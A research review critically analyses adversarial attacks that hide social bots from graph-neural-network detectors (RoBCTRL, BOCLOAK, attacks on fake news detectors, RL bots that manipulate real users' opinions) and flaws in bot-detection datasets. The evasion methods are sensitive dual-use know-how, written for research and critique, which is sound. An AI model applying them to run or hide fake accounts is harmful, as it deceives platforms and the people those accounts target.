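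Le and colleagues trained the agents on synthetic networks and tested them on 90 real networks of Twitter users who had spread news articles. In 98% of cases, the bot survived until every user followed it. That figure fell to 64% when a standard method for finding influential users replaced the second agent, and to 56% when the bot approached the most-followed users first. The trained agent began with ordinary users and left influential ones for later, because winning over an influential user takes repeated approaches, which distort the bot's mix of activities.

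Those results depend on a generous rule for follow-backs. A user follows the bot after either one or three approaches, and the chance of needing three is

$$1 - \frac{1 + \text{bot's followers}}{1 + \text{user's followers}}$$

In the experiment, a bot with 9 followers that approaches a user with 99 has a 90% chance of needing three attempts, but no user ever refuses permanently. Real users on Renren refused most requests from fake accounts. The random forest detector also used only ten activity statistics, so the experiment doesn't show how well the bot would evade a graph-based detector.

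The first attack of this kind on graph neural networks in social media targeted fake news detectors. Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, used a graph that links users to the articles they have shared. If an account that has shared a fake article later shares real ones, the fake article looks more trustworthy. Three agents controlled separate groups of existing accounts. The "bots" had shared one article, the "cyborgs" had shared more than ten, and the "crowd workers" had shared more than twenty, all of them real. The agents all received the same reward, 1 or −1, from a surrogate model of the same type as the victim detector.

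After the attack on the PolitiFact dataset, a GCN detector misclassified 92% of the fake articles. A graph attention network (GAT), which weights neighbours by attention, misclassified 33%, and GraphSAGE, which averages over a random sample of neighbours, misclassified 28%. Adding links at random gave rates of 45%, 14% and 13%, respectively. These rates include articles that the detectors got wrong before the attack. Cooperation between agents raised the rate against GAT from 17% for the best single agent to 33%, but it made little difference against the GCN, where the cyborg agent alone reached 91%.

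### How RoBCTRL works

RoBCTRL, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2025, applies this template to bot detection and adds accounts generated by a diffusion model, a model that learns to remove noise from data. The generated accounts imitate bots whose operators steal real users' profiles and alter them slightly. *CALEB* (2022) had also generated synthetic bots, as vectors of 310 features, but to improve detectors.

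The model starts from the feature vector $x_0$ of a real user, which combines profile data with text converted to numbers, and adds random noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar a_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar a_t}\; \epsilon$$

The noise $\epsilon$ comes from a normal distribution, and $\bar a_t$ shrinks with each step $t$, so later steps contain more noise. With $\bar a_t = 0.96$, a feature value of 1.5 and a noise value of −0.5 give 1.37. A small neural network learns to recover $x_0$ from the noisy version. To make a new account, the model adds noise to a real user's vector, because starting from pure noise would lose the user's individual traits. It then removes the noise in steps, each of which moves the vector towards the network's current guess at the original.

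One agent controls 100 automated bots with few links and little personal information, another controls 50 cyborgs with fuller profiles, and a third controls 50 of the generated accounts, which Yang and colleagues call evolving bots. The automated bots and cyborgs come from the dataset. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. It selects a target account and summarises the state as two vectors, one for the target and one for the whole graph.
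2. Each agent proposes a link from the account under its control that has the highest estimated value.
3. The attack picks one of the three proposals according to preset probabilities and adds that link.
4. A surrogate GCN classifies the target again. All three agents receive 1 if its answer is wrong and −1 if it is right, and update their estimates.

The simplest summary of the graph is the average over all accounts, which blurs everything together. An optional extension groups the accounts into communities and summarises each one, so the agents have far fewer units to distinguish than there are accounts. To find the communities, it minimises structural entropy, to which each group $g$ contributes

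$$-\frac{c_g}{V} \log_2 \frac{V_g}{V_{\text{parent}}}$$

where $c_g$ is the number of links leaving the group, $V_g$ is the sum of its members' link counts, $V_{\text{parent}}$ is the same sum for the larger group that contains it, and $V$ is the sum for the whole graph. Suppose that $V$ is 100 and a top-level group has a sum of 20. It contributes 0.09 if 4 links leave it and 0.28 if 12 do, so the method favours groups with few outside links.

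The extension made attacks about 5% faster on average. On the small dataset Cresci-15 it also lowered the detectors' accuracy by a further 1 to 2 points, which is less than the standard deviation between runs.

### Results on three datasets

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on six graph neural networks: GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE, SGC (a simplified GCN), APPNP (which classifies accounts by their features and then smooths the results over the links) and AirGNN (which adjusts how much neighbours count for each account). The table shows accuracy before and after the attack, without the grouping extension. The last row shows the accuracy of giving every account the more common label, calculated from each dataset's mix of labels.

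| Detector | TwiBot-20 | Cresci-15 | MGTAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.1% → 71.9% | 91.8% → 63.2% | 78.5% → 76.1% |
| GAT | 85.5% → 54.1% | 92.0% → 48.2% | 73.0% → 72.2% |
| GraphSAGE | 85.4% → 84.0% | 95.1% → 56.6% | 85.7% → 83.4% |
| AirGNN | 72.7% → 55.3% | 94.4% → 45.2% | 72.4% → 72.2% |
| APPNP | 76.2% → 65.1% | 94.6% → 49.3% | 83.7% → 77.1% |
| SGC | 78.4% → 69.1% | 92.0% → 53.3% | 75.8% → 74.1% |
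| Same label for all | 55.7% (bot) | 63.2% (bot) | 73.1% (human) |

Yang and colleagues attribute the small drops on MGTAB, 0.2 to 6.6 points, to its density. MGTAB has about 167 links per account, while Cresci-15 has about 2.7. The attack's edge budget was roughly half a link per account on both, so the new links made up a much smaller share of the links on MGTAB.

They attribute GraphSAGE's stability on TwiBot-20 to its sampling of neighbours, which discards many of the added links. This is at best part of the explanation, because a random sample contains, on average, the same share of added links as the full neighbourhood. A likelier reason is that GraphSAGE processes an account's own vector separately from its neighbours', and the BotHP tests showed that features alone are enough for high accuracy on TwiBot-20. A standard GAT combines the account's own vector with its neighbours' in one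 weighted average, so new neighbours can reduce the weight on the account's own vector.

The detectors rank differently than in the fake news study, where the GCN was by far the easiest to mislead. On TwiBot-20, GAT lost 31 points and the GCN only 7, even though the surrogate was also a GCN.

### Bots that escape and real users who get flagged

The agents earn the same reward for making a real user look like a bot as for making a bot look real. Accuracy also counts both errors equally, and Yang and colleagues don't report them separately. An operator hiding fake accounts gains little when the detector flags real users, and a platform would notice many such errors.

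The results suggest that this happened. After the attack, the GCN's accuracy on Cresci-15 was 63.2%, exactly what it would score by labelling every account a bot. On TwiBot-20, if the test accounts have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, GAT's accuracy of 54.1% could mean that it missed 82% of the bots and flagged no real users, which would be a major success for the operator. It could equally mean that GAT flagged every real user and missed only 3% of the bots, which would be close to a complete failure for the operator.

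On MGTAB, GAT and AirGNN were no more accurate before the attack than a detector that labels every account human, so they may have been catching hardly any bots. Their accuracy fell by less than one point, possibly only because they had so few correct bot detections to lose. On MGTAB-Large, a sparser graph with the same labelled accounts, the accuracy of five of the six detectors fell from 82–84% to 71–72%. That is also about the accuracy of labelling every account human, so the attack may have hidden nearly all the bots, in which case the drop of about 11 points would understate its effect.

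### One random seed and weak baselines

The main comparison used a single random seed, and repeated runs elsewhere in the paper gave different results. The average drop over the six detectors was 41 points on Cresci-15 and 2 points on MGTAB in the main comparison, but about 15 and 13 points in the repeated runs. GAT's accuracy on Cresci-15 fell to 48% in the main comparison and 78% in the repeated runs, while GraphSAGE's accuracy on MGTAB fell to 83% and 75%. A larger edge budget might explain the greater damage on MGTAB, but not the smaller damage on Cresci-15. The repeated runs therefore give little support to the idea that density protected MGTAB.

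RoBCTRL easily beat the other attacks, but they were weak. On Cresci-15, random links lowered the GCN's accuracy to 89.2%, while the gradient attack FGA lowered it only to 90.7%. FGA easily beat random links in Alom and colleagues' comparison, so its worse-than-random result here suggests that the set-up didn't suit it. Yang and colleagues left gradient attacks out of the tests on large graphs because of their memory use. PR-BCD, a gradient attack that avoids this problem, would have been a stronger comparison.

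The tests with fewer types of bot don't clearly show that the generated accounts matter either. On TwiBot-20, GAT's accuracy fell to 59.5% with automated bots alone, 54.4% with cyborgs added, and 54.1% with the generated accounts added as well. On Cresci-15, adding the generated accounts lowered the GCN's accuracy by a further 10 points but slightly raised that of GraphSAGE and AirGNN. Each addition also seems to have given the attack more accounts to control, so it is hard to separate the effect of their type from the effect of their number.

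### Are the generated accounts plausible?

Yang and colleagues argue that the attack is hard to notice because statistics of the whole graph, such as the distribution of links per account, barely change. As with Nettack's similar rule, these statistics reveal little about individual accounts. On TwiBot-20, the budget of 4% of existing links is about 9,100 links, all from 200 accounts, or roughly 45 each. The published average number of links per account rose by only half as much as this implies, so the true figure may be nearer 23. Either number could be conspicuous for an automated bot with few links of its own, but it barely changes an average over 229,580 accounts. On the much smaller Cresci-15, the attack visibly changed one statistic, increasing the largest connected group from 1,275 accounts to 1,778.

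RoBCTRL's generated accounts exist only as feature vectors. *My Brother Helps Me* converted part of its generated vector back into follower counts and profile settings. RoBCTRL has no such step, so a vector may not correspond to a biography and posts that somebody could write. Yang and colleagues also don't report how close the copies are to the originals, or how many generated accounts the detectors flagged as bots.

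Text is the easier part to make real. *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (2025) trains a language model to write tweets for bots. The model writes several candidate sets of tweets for each bot, and a detector estimates how likely the account is to be human with each set, keeping all other accounts unchanged. The detector adapts during training, unlike those in the RoBCTRL tests, which stayed fixed.

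Other researchers have tested trained bots on people. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a five-day experiment on a research platform built to resemble Twitter. The experimenters recruited 225 people, of whom 86 took an active part, and ran 80 bots in four campaigns, each controlled by its own agent. An agent could make its bots post, like, follow or stay inactive, and could replace a suspended account from a reserve. It earned rewards for gaining human followers and shifting people's opinions, and lost points when a detector suspended a bot. The agents trained on simulated users, but in the experiment real people decided whether to follow back.

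The participants never reported 38 of the 80 bots. A random forest trained on TwiBot-20 had an F1 of 0.559 on the experiment's accounts and 0.723 after La Gatta and colleagues retrained it on data from the experiment. Labelling every account a bot would have given an F1 of 0.678.

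## What happens when an attack must respect limits on who follows whom?

Several of the attacks described so far can freely add links from real users to fake accounts, although only the real users can create those links. Mukherjee, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Network-Based Bot Detection*, measured how much four standard attacks depend on adding such links. Against the detector BotRGCN, the attacks hid between 51% and 99% of their targets by changing one link per target. When the attacks could not add new human followers, none hid more than 10%.

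The BOCLOAK attack obeys the ban on certain follows and still hid 58% to 99% of its targets. However, the published algorithm changes more than links, and it relies on knowing which bots the detector misses.

### The rules

BOCLOAK's attacker may add or remove only the target account's links and may not query the victim detector. Other bots may start following the target, but humans may not. An edge budget limits the attacker to one, three or five changes. In node injection, the new account may only add links and must look newly created.

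Real users accept some requests from fake accounts, so an attack that never gains a human follower gives a low estimate of what an operator could achieve with links.

### Standard attacks under the ban

Mukherjee and colleagues drew 50 bots from each of three datasets and attacked them one at a time, changing one of the bot's links and then restoring the graph before the next attack. The detector had caught every target beforehand, so the success rates don't include bots it was already missing. Two of the datasets, Cresci-2015 and TwiBot-22, contain real Twitter accounts. The third, BotSim-24, is a simulated network of 2,907 accounts with bots that closely imitate humans.

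The table shows the share of targets that BotRGCN classified as human after the change. Each arrow points from the rate without the rules to the rate with them.

| Attack | Cresci-2015 | TwiBot-22 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 94.7% → 4.3% | 79.8% → 9.3% | 56.6% → 0.0% |
| FGA | 96.9% → 4.0% | 71.9% → 4.0% | 55.7% → 0.0% |
| PR-BCD | 96.4% → 4.1% | 75.8% → 8.7% | 50.6% → 2.0% |
| GOttack | 98.5% → 3.6% | 84.3% → 6.9% | 57.2% → 0.0% |
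| Random link, with the rules | 8.7% | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| BOCLOAK, with the rules | 99.3% | 86.7% | 58.2% |

BotRGCN's design helps explain the collapse. It averages an account's followers separately from the accounts it follows. Bots have few links of either kind, with an average of 3.6 links in TwiBot-22 and 0.2 in Cresci-2015. A single human follower can therefore make up a bot's whole follower average, while following a human changes only the average for the accounts the bot follows.

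Mukherjee and colleagues also claim that one human follower misleads the detector in 81.5% of cases. Their plotted counts show only that human followers and detection errors occur together. Bots that attract human followers may also have better profiles, which would mislead the detector on their own. The experiment in the table is better evidence because it changed a link of a bot that the detector had caught and then rechecked its label. But the attack methods selected the link, which wasn't necessarily a new human follower.

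Attacks could probably succeed more often under the rules than these rates suggest. On Cresci-2015 and BotSim-24, all four attacks did worse than a random link, which suggests that the set-up handicapped them. They planned their changes on a plain graph convolutional network, which ignores the direction of links and so can't distinguish following a human from being followed by one. PR-BCD's settings also treated the graph as undirected. On TwiBot-22, the attacks searched only accounts within two links of the target, and at most 50,000 of them. An attack that ranked only the permitted links, using a surrogate model that accounted for direction, might do better than 9%.

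Raising the budget to five changes helped a little. Under the rules, PR-BCD hid 25% of the TwiBot-22 targets, Nettack hid 14%, and random links hid 11%.

### Optimal transport

BOCLOAK compares accounts by their neighbourhoods using optimal transport. This method measures how different two distributions are by the least work needed to turn one into the other, like reshaping one pile of earth into another.

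Suppose that a bot has two neighbours, whose accounts are 1 and 6 years old, and a human has two neighbours aged 2 and 8. Each neighbour carries half of its neighbourhood's weight. Let the cost of matching two neighbours be the square of their difference in age:

| | Human's neighbour, aged 2 | Human's neighbour, aged 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Bot's neighbour, aged 1 | 1 | 49 |
| Bot's neighbour, aged 6 | 16 | 4 |

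A transport plan specifies how much weight moves from each row to each column. Matching the younger neighbours with each other and the older ones with each other has a cost of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5, while the opposite matching has a cost of 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 16 = 32.5. The distance between the two neighbourhoods is the lowest cost of any plan, which is 2.5.

In general, with costs $C_{ij}$ and neighbour weights $a_i$ and $b_j$, BOCLOAK looks for the plan $P$ that solves

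$$\min_{P \ge 0} \; \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} C_{ij} + \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\left(\log P_{ij} - 1\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j P_{ij} = a_i, \;\; \sum_i P_{ij} = b_j$$

The term with $\varepsilon$ favors plans that spread the weight out, and it guarantees a single best plan. A fast procedure called Sinkhorn iteration finds this plan by rescaling the rows and columns in turn until they have the required totals. The distance is the transport cost $\sum P_{ij} C_{ij}$ of that plan, without the $\varepsilon$ term.

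Too large an $\varepsilon$ blurs the comparison. In the example, $\varepsilon = 10$ keeps 95% of the weight on the two good matches and gives a distance of 3.9. With $\varepsilon = 100$, only 57% stays on them and the distance rises to 15.3.

### How BOCLOAK builds a disguise

BOCLOAK gives the target a neighbourhood like that of a bot that has already escaped detection. It works in four steps:

1. **Describe each neighbourhood as a distribution.** Every neighbour becomes a vector that records whether it is a human or a bot, how many links it has, which of the two accounts follows the other, what its profile and posts contain, and how old it is. Well-connected and old neighbours weigh more. A neighbour's weight is proportional to $(1 + 0.8 \ln(1 + \text{links})) \times (1 + 0.2 \times \text{age})$, with age on a scale from 0 to 1. If an account has one neighbour with 99 links and the maximum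 age, and another that is brand new with a single link, their weights are 78% and 22%.
2. **Learn a distance.** A small neural network transforms the neighbours' vectors before BOCLOAK computes the costs between them. For each bot, BOCLOAK then calculates a margin, the distance to the nearest human minus the distance to the nearest other bot. Training pushes the margin below 0.1 for bots that the detector misses and above 0.1 for bots that it catches.
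3. **Find templates.** A bot can serve as a template if its margin is below the threshold, the detector classifies it as human, and it has few enough links to fit the budget. BOCLOAK draws templates at random, favouring those with few links and those without human followers, and uses each for at most three targets where it can. If there are no templates, it imitates a nearby human.
4. **Copy the template's links.** The target follows accounts that the template follows, and bots that follow the template follow the target. BOCLOAK skips the template's human followers because of the ban.

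BOCLOAK can copy a subset of the accounts that a template follows. It is meant to choose the ones that do most to make the template look human, by computing the transport plan between the template and its nearest human and keeping the neighbours with the most mass in it. But the published formula scores neighbour $i$ by its row total, $\sum_j P_{ij}$, and the constraints fix that total at $a_i$ whatever the human's neighbourhood looks like. In the example, both rows add up to 0.5 under every possible plan. Apart from small errors from stopping Sinkhorn iteration early, the formula therefore keeps the neighbours with the largest weights, which are the old and well-connected accounts. As published, the transport calculation can influence which bots become templates, but not which of their links the target copies.

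### BOCLOAK's results

With one change per target, BOCLOAK hid 86.7% of the TwiBot-22 targets from BotRGCN and 58.2% of the BotSim-24 targets. Two other detectors, GAT and Simple-HGN, missed between 89% and 96% of the targets on every dataset. Allowing more changes helped most on BotSim-24, where BOCLOAK hid 93.3% of the targets from BotRGCN with three changes and 99.3% with five.

BOCLOAK lost its advantage when the other attacks were free to add human followers. With one change, GOttack nearly matched it, at 84.3% on TwiBot-22 and 57.2% on BotSim-24. With five changes, GOttack did better on TwiBot-22, at 99.6% compared with 94.0%.

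Mukherjee and colleagues then combined BotRGCN with three defences from the general literature. GNNGuard discards links between accounts with dissimilar features, GRAND randomly drops account data during training, and RobustGCN gives less weight to neighbours whose vectors are uncertain. The table shows the share of targets that BOCLOAK hid.

| Dataset and budget | No defence | GNNGuard | GRAND | RobustGCN |
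|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-22, one change | 86.7% | 84.7% | 83.7% | 85.3% |
| TwiBot-22, five changes | 94.0% | 90.0% | 93.7% | 88.3% |
| BotSim-24, one change | 58.2% | 52.7% | 55.0% | 55.1% |
| BotSim-24, five changes | 99.3% | 79.2% | 92.3% | 66.2% |

The defences greatly reduced BOCLOAK's success only on BotSim-24, and only when it could make more than one change. With three changes, its success there fell from 93% to 67% against GNNGuard and to 64% against RobustGCN. Each defence also lowered BotRGCN's F1 when there was no attack, from 0.96 to about 0.91 on BotSim-24 and from 0.58 to between 0.51 and 0.56 on TwiBot-22. GNNGuard did more against the standard attacks. When Nettack did not have to follow the rules, GNNGuard cut its success on TwiBot-22 from 80% to 42%.

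For node injection, Mukherjee and colleagues compared BOCLOAK only with random linking, saying that nobody had yet designed a node injection attack for social graphs. But their bibliography lists *My Brother Helps Me*, which presented one in 2023. The table shows how often BotRGCN classified the new account as human.

| Links of the new account | TwiBot-22, random | TwiBot-22, BOCLOAK | BotSim-24, random | BotSim-24, BOCLOAK |
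|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3% | 98.1% | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Up to 3 | 25.3% | 98.0% | 4.0% | 32.0% |
| Up to 5 | 36.7% | 97.2% | 3.3% | 47.5% |
| 20 | 96.7% | 97.2% | 22.0% | 67.5% |

The results on Cresci-2015 were close to those on TwiBot-22. On both datasets, random linking with 20 links hid nearly every new account, so only the tests with fewer links show a clear difference between BOCLOAK and random linking. On BotSim-24 with a single link, BOCLOAK was barely better than random linking. None of the tests includes a new account without links, which would show how many new accounts pass as human on their profiles alone.

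The paper's abstract is imprecise in stating that BOCLOAK achieves "up to 80.13% higher" success rates than other attacks. The figure must mean percentage points, since 86.7% is more than nine times Nettack's 9.3%. It also isn't the maximum, since BOCLOAK's lead over the best standard attack with one change ranges from 56 to 95 points across the three datasets and the three detectors above, and averages 81.

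The claim of 99.8% less graphics memory holds on TwiBot-22, where BOCLOAK used 13 megabytes and the standard attack that used the least memory needed 5,982. On BotSim-24 the reduction was 93%. These measurements are for an attack that looks up precomputed distances. Calculating the distance from every bot in TwiBot-22 to every other account would require solving about 140 billion transport problems, which BOCLOAK avoids by considering only bots with few links. Mukherjee and colleagues presented the attack in July 2026 at ICML, a large machine learning conference, and the conference abstract repeats both figures from the January 2026 preprint.

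Some of the preprint's detailed numbers need correcting too. Several one-change results in its main table, including all of BOCLOAK's results for Simple-HGN on TwiBot-22, match the three-change results in the appendix. The differences are at most three percentage points. Some of the stated spreads are also too small for 50 targets. Each target counts for two points, so a mean of 99.34% implies a standard deviation of at least 0.9 between runs, but the table gives 0.29. The 0.29 may be a standard error over many runs.

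### Links or profiles?

The published algorithm first copies the template's features to the target, except those that depend on time, such as the account's age, and then copies the links. Mukherjee and colleagues describe this algorithm as their edge editing attack, so the feature copying seems to apply to existing bots as well as new ones. Elsewhere they write that they assume fixed feature vectors throughout, which may only mean that each account has a single snapshot of its profile and posts.

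The standard attacks could not replace a bot's profile. The settings for FGA disable changes to features, PR-BCD changes only links by design, and Nettack stopped when it ran out of permissible link changes. BOCLOAK's lead under the rules is therefore the lead of an attack that can replace a bot's profile over attacks that can only change links.

An attack that copied both the template's features and its links would almost always succeed. BotRGCN's label for an account depends only on accounts within two links of it, so a target with the template's profile and only the template's links has nearly the same inputs as the template. BOCLOAK picks templates that the detector labels as human, so the detector should label the target as human too.

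How much the links contribute is unclear, because no experiment copies only the profile or only the links. On TwiBot-22, the evidence points towards the profile. Four attacks that changed one permitted link hid at most 9% of targets, and defences that work on links hardly affected BOCLOAK. The links seem to matter more on BotSim-24, since success rose with the budget and RobustGCN reduced it by a third when the budget was five.

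On BotSim-24, the attack hid 58% of existing bots but only 14.5% of new ones with one link, and 99% of existing bots but 47% of new ones with five. This gap is hard to reconcile with the algorithm. Mukherjee and colleagues describe injection as editing an account that starts with no links, so if editing replaces the target's profile and links, the attack should hide new and existing bots about equally often. New accounts can't copy the template account's age, which might explain some of the difference.

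An operator could copy a biography, a picture or a style of posting, but can't simply set an account's number of followers or verified badge. If an attack also copies these two features, which BotRGCN uses, it is less realistic than its rules make it seem.

### A disguise built on the detector's mistakes

BOCLOAK relies on the detector's output to train the distance, choose templates and check the target's label after each edit. The first two steps require knowing which bots the detector misses, and the third is needed because the limit of three targets per template counts only successful uses. Mukherjee and colleagues list no surrogate model for BOCLOAK, and they write of a template that "the victim model predicts it as human", so the labels come from the detector under attack.

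On TwiBot-22 with a budget of five, BOCLOAK kept 3,638 of 15,347 candidate templates. This selection depends on the detector's label for each candidate, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on queries.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested BOCLOAK with parts removed, and the results suggest that this information matters a great deal. The table shows the share of targets hidden from BotRGCN with five changes.

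| Version | Cresci-2015 | TwiBot-22 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 99.7% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| No penalty for spread-out plans | 96.9% | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| Neighbours' age ignored | 87.2% | 83.9% | 85.2% |
| Neighbours' number of links ignored | 73.2% | 71.0% | 69.2% |
| No penalty for implausible matches | 58.0% | 55.2% | 60.3% |
| No training on the detector's mistakes | 38.2% | 22.5% | 32.5% |

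Removing the training on the detector's mistakes weakened the attack by far the most. This is also evidence that copying just any escaped bot is not enough, because the reduced version should still have picked its templates from bots that the detector misses. The cause may be that an untrained distance leaves few bots below the margin threshold, so the attack often has to imitate a human instead.

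BOCLOAK also needs careful tuning. On BotSim-24, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.2 to 1 lowered its success rate from 99% to 18%. On TwiBot-22, the same change made almost no difference (94% and 93%). An operator who can't see the detector's labels would have no reliable way to find the right value.

### Who follows the disguised bots?

BOCLOAK seldom uses the links that an operator controls most directly, which are those to the accounts the target follows. Most of its templates on TwiBot-22 follow nobody, and they typically have a few bot followers. Bots follow 85.5% of the templates, and these templates make up 95.8% of the total weight when BOCLOAK draws templates at random.

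The operator would need to control those followers. BOCLOAK takes them from the template's neighbourhood without checking that they belong to the same operator as the target. TwiBot-22 has almost 140,000 bots, many presumably run by unrelated people, and one operator can't make another's bots follow an account. Operators could use their own bots instead, but these would have different profiles and links from the ones BOCLOAK copied.

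In one edit that Mukherjee and colleagues describe, the target was a bot about 5.6 years old. Two bots followed it, and it followed two bots and a human. The template had four links. The edit removed all five of the target's links and added four new ones, so that two bots followed it and it followed one bot and one human. The detector then classified it as human.

That is nine changes, but the algorithm counts only added links towards the budget, so it recorded four. The published steps don't mention deleting links, so it is unclear how often this happened. If it was routine, BOCLOAK could replace a whole neighbourhood in a test that allowed the other attacks to add or remove only one link.

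Deleting links is easy for an operator but may defeat the purpose of the account. A fake account that drops its real followers to look human can no longer reach them. Mukherjee and colleagues prefer bots that escaped detection to humans as templates, because bots tend to keep links that serve their operators, for example by promoting something.

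## What do the public datasets contain, and what do they leave out?

The graph attacks on bot detectors described so far all ran on some of the same five public datasets. Four consist of Twitter accounts, and the fifth, BotSim-24, mixes real Reddit users with simulated bots.

| Dataset | Period of collection | Humans | Bots | Unlabelled accounts | What links two accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
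| Cresci-15 | 2012–2013 | 1,950 | 3,351 | 0 | Follows |
| TwiBot-20 | July–September 2020 | 5,237 | 6,589 | 217,754 | Follows |
| TwiBot-22 | January–March 2022 | 860,057 | 139,943 | 0 | Follows |
| MGTAB | Published 2023 | 7,451 | 2,748 | 400,000 | Follows, mentions, replies, quotes, shared web addresses, shared hashtags |
| BotSim-24 | June 2023–June 2024 | 1,907 | 1,000 | 0 | Comments and replies |

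### How researchers chose and labelled the accounts

Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2015), in *Fame for sale*, built Cresci-15 to study fake followers, which sellers create in bulk to make their customers look popular. In April 2013 they ordered 3,000 fake followers from three websites for a total of $46. Two sellers delivered more than promised, and Twitter suspended 155 of the third seller's accounts before the researchers could collect their data, which left 3,351. The dataset also has 1,950 human accounts. Of these, 469 belonged to people who had followed @TheFakeProject and solved a CAPTCHA. The other 1,481 had used the hashtag of Italy's 2013 election, and two sociologists had checked them by hand, discarding any without a biography or a profile picture.

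Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) aimed for more variety in *TwiBot-20*. They started from 40 users in politics, business, entertainment and sport, and followed links between accounts for up to three steps. Five crowd workers judged each account by signs such as repeated tweets and irrelevant links. If four of the five agreed, that became the label. Otherwise the researchers sent the account simple questions by direct message, then judged the remaining cases themselves and discarded those they could not agree on. They labelled every account verified by Twitter as human, whatever the crowd workers thought.

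Collection of TwiBot-22 began with the Twitter account of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. At each step, the researchers retrieved up to 1,000 followers and 1,000 followed accounts of one user and kept six of them, chosen to differ in some property such as follower count. Members of their research group then labeled 1,000 accounts. Eight hand-written rules and seven models trained on 800 of those accounts voted on the rest of the dataset, and a final classifier trained on the combined votes produced the published labels.

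On the 200 accounts held back for checking, 90.5% of the labels were right. The *TwiBot-22* paper compares this with 80% for TwiBot-20, but 80% was the pass mark for an individual crowd worker's test questions, not the accuracy of the finished labels. The 90.5% also doesn't show how reliable the bot labels are, because only 14% of the accounts are labelled as bots. If the 200 had the same mix, calling all of them human would have scored 86%. With that mix, if all the errors were humans labelled as bots, only about a third of the labelled bots would be bots, but if all the errors were bots labelled as humans, all of the labelled bots would be bots.

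Three of the seven models that voted on TwiBot-22's labels were graph neural networks, including the type used in BotRGCN. A graph-based detector may therefore match those labels partly because it resembles the models that helped produce them.

*MGTAB* (Shi, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) has the most careful human labelling. It started from 100 accounts active in the debate over Japan's plan to release nuclear wastewater into the sea, and kept only accounts connected with that debate. Nine specialists independently labelled each of 10,199 accounts, with the majority deciding each label. Three others re-examined a tenth of the accounts and agreed with 97.8% of the bot labels. This shows that specialists agree with one another, but they could still be wrong. The sample is also narrow, since bots that sell followers or advertise products may rarely mention nuclear wastewater.

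### Why papers report different numbers of links

Published link counts for the same dataset differ by a factor of up to several hundred, mostly because some papers count each tweet as a link between an account and its post.

| Dataset | Links between accounts in the dataset | Larger published count | What the larger count adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15 | About 14,000 | 7,086,134 | 2.8 million tweets, and links to accounts outside the dataset |
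| TwiBot-20 | 227,979 | 455,958 | Each follow a second time |
| TwiBot-20 | 227,979 | 33,716,171 | 33.5 million tweets |
| TwiBot-22 | 3,743,634 | 170,185,937 | Tweets, hashtags and lists |
| MGTAB | About 1.7 million, labelled accounts only | Over 100 million | Links of the 400,000 unlabelled accounts |
| BotSim-24 | 46,518 | | |

Subtracting the tweets reconciles the figures. Without them, Cresci-15 has 4,258,377 links, exactly the sum of the follower and followed totals in Cresci and colleagues' table. Nearly all of these links lead to accounts that nobody collected. The 14,000 is an estimate from the 2.7 links per account in the RoBCTRL experiments, and the MGTAB figure also comes from those experiments. For TwiBot-20, subtracting the tweets leaves 227,979 links, half the 455,958 follow relationships that Feng and colleagues report, presumably because they counted each follow once for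 the follower and once for the account followed.

These corrections change what the graphs look like. TwiBot-20 has fewer links than accounts, so it must consist of at least 1,600 disconnected pieces. By comparison, the Twitter crawl behind *SybilFrame* had about 12 mutual links per account. On TwiBot-20, a detector can learn very little from whether an account's neighbours are linked to each other, although this was one of the clearest signs of a fake account on Renren.

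Unlike the other datasets, MGTAB also links two accounts that use the same hashtag, whether or not either has noticed the other. A fake account could link itself to any number of real users by posting a popular hashtag, so a rule that attackers cannot force real users to follow them back would not limit an attack on that part of the graph. Hashtag links are also poor evidence of whether an account is fake. A plain graph convolutional network reached 76.3% accuracy with hashtag links alone and 84.1% with only the links to followed accounts.

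### One question that nearly solves a dataset

Sampling and labeling leave traces in the datasets that a detector can learn instead of real differences between humans and bots. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, looked for such traces by training decision trees that used at most four yes-or-no questions to classify each account. If bot detection is as hard as researchers believe, such simple trees should do badly.

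Hays and colleagues found that a shallow decision tree, which classifies accounts by asking a few yes-or-no questions, did almost as well as the best published detector on most of the eleven Twitter datasets they tested. On TwiBot-20, asking only whether an account was verified gave 82% accuracy, five points below the best detector. On Cresci-15, three questions gave 98%. On Cresci-17, asking whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" also gave 98%, because the human accounts came from a project that used Twitter to detect natural disasters. Hays and colleagues at first guessed the wrong project, and the dataset's creators later identified the right one, but the correction doesn't change the result.

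Checking whether an account is verified works on TwiBot-20 partly because the badge determined the label. This may also be why BotRGCN relied most on yes-or-no properties, which include verification. TwiBot-22's hand-written rules also used verification as an input. X has since begun selling the badge, so a detector that learned to treat verified accounts as genuine would now do the same for any account that pays for one.

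Simple rules could still be acceptable if bots were simple. To test this, Hays and colleagues trained random forests on all but one dataset and tested them on the remaining one. Accuracy on TwiBot-20 was 52%, worse than calling every account a bot. It was 87% on Cresci-15, but some of its accounts also appear in the training datasets. A small decision tree identified which of seven datasets a spam account came from with 97% accuracy. The forests used only four counts, such as followers and tweets, so a graph neural network might transfer better. In the *TwiBot-22* experiments, BotRGCN transferred best between ten communities of users, but the same procedure had labelled all ten.

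Hays and colleagues did not examine MGTAB or TwiBot-22. For MGTAB, the published figures allow a rough version of the same test. Shi and colleagues measured how much each feature reduces the uncertainty about whether an account is a bot, in bits. With 27% bots, the total uncertainty is

$$H = -0.27 \log_2 0.27 - 0.73 \log_2 0.73 \approx 0.84$$

and the ratio of followers to followed accounts removes 0.39 of it. One number thus settles nearly half the question. Careful labelling evidently did not make the dataset hard, though here the signal may be real, since buying or trading followers does distort that ratio.

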